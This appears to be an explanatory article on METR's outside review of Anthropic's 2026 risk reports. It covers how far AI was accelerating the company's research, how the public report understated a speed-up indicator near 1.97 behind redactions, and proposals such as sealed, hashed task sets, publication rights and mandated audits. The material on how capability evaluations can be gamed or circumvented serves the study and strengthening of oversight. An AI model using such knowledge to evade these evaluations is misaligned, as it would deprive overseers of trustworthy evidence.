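Sixteen answers can establish little about what a company's researchers think. Suppose 17% of them think that a model could do a colleague's job. The chance that a random sample of 16 includes none of that 17% is 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%, so a unanimous "no" would be only modest evidence that the view is rare. One wrong answer would also affect the result more than it would in a survey of a thousand.

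METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a possibility between no effect and full automation, in which AI speeds up research substantially while people still do part of the work. METR's later assessment suggests that this happened.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed if it had considered only the report's evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published two versions of its review, one of the original text and one that anticipated the changes. This let readers see what METR had objected to before the company responded.

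### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. The company told the public that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its products and systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was noticeably less confident in that assessment than in February because its best tests had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document.

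METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true of an indicator at 1.97, but readers of the public report could not have known that the indicator was within 2% of the threshold, or that Anthropic thought the threshold might already have been passed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

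METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because a warning threshold is meant to come before the danger.

The public got this correction on November 5, twelve weeks after the original report. An outside review could have started sooner. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had the power to request one but had not.

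### Anthropic's response and its threshold

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, responded that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. Brinsa quotes him as writing that AI was making the company's research faster, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

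The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on severe risks, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than growth in computing or other resources.

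In early November, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project and had not seen the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already met it. METR's central estimates, that progress was about twice as fast and that AI was the main cause, support her view.

METR's report does not settle the matter, though, because it compares recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If the policy's baseline rate was higher than that average, the ratio would be smaller. The estimate for all developers, 1.4, would fall well short of the policy's threshold.

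On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold. But outsiders can't check an expectation against past scores, and Anthropic's forecasts were among the evidence that METR could not describe. The admission is fairly credible, because a company about to sell shares has little reason to invent a safety problem.

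### Making the checks stronger

METR and a developer could agree on the models, benchmarks, dates and assumption about task difficulty before anyone looks at the scores, then publish the resulting ratio whatever it is. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices, so a prior agreement would prevent either side from choosing a method because it liked the answer. The chosen method could still be wrong, so METR should also publish the alternatives. Anthropic could similarly state in advance which index, earlier period and ratio would count for its own threshold.

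With sealed task sets, outsiders would not have to rely on the company's own tests. An outside group would write the tasks and publish a hash, a short code calculated from the task file that would no longer match if anyone changed the tasks. The group would then run the tasks on old and new models, including unreleased ones. Since developers could not have trained on the tasks or used them to choose between versions, the results would help show whether 1.9 or 1.4 is closer to the truth. The tasks would have to run on secure computers that the developer could not inspect, and the evaluators would need access to the models, which METR did not request this time. Sealed tests would also be expensive to replace. Kinniment and colleagues found that even public models' abilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

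Giving METR a stronger right to publish would help with the redactions. At present METR can say that important evidence is missing, but it can't override the company's decision to remove it. The two sides could agree beforehand on a list of results that METR may always publish, such as slope ratios and the company's own estimates of its speed-up. A neutral third party could settle disputes about everything else. The company could then keep a new training method secret, but it couldn't withhold a number just because it was unwelcome.

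The case for secrecy is much stronger for methods than for results. A detailed account of how Anthropic improved its training could help competitors copy it, and so speed up the progress that worries METR. A figure such as 1.97 would help them far less. Some results do reveal methods, however. If a company published separate rates of progress for each stage of training, competitors could work out where to put more effort. A delay of a year or two might make such figures safe to release, but by then the models they describe would have helped to build several successors. Delayed publication would let other researchers test METR's judgement, but timely oversight would require somebody with authority to see the evidence immediately.

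Companies have voluntarily offered outsiders some access. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluators embedded in the leading AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports giving them access like an employee's. Voluntary access has the weakness that METR identified, because a company can stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic instead. A subpoena could obtain the unredacted report without making it public, but it would cover only one company on one occasion.

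Regular audits required by law would be harder to avoid. In 2026, Illinois passed the first state law of this kind, SB 315, which requires large AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The value of these audits will depend on whether auditors can examine unreleased models and capability data, and on how much they can publish. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, as they do for their accounts, a lenient auditor may win more business than a strict one.

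The audits will start at the beginning of 2028, fourteen months after METR's report, which is late for the problem METR studied. At twice the old pace, those fourteen months would bring as much progress as twenty-eight months did before.
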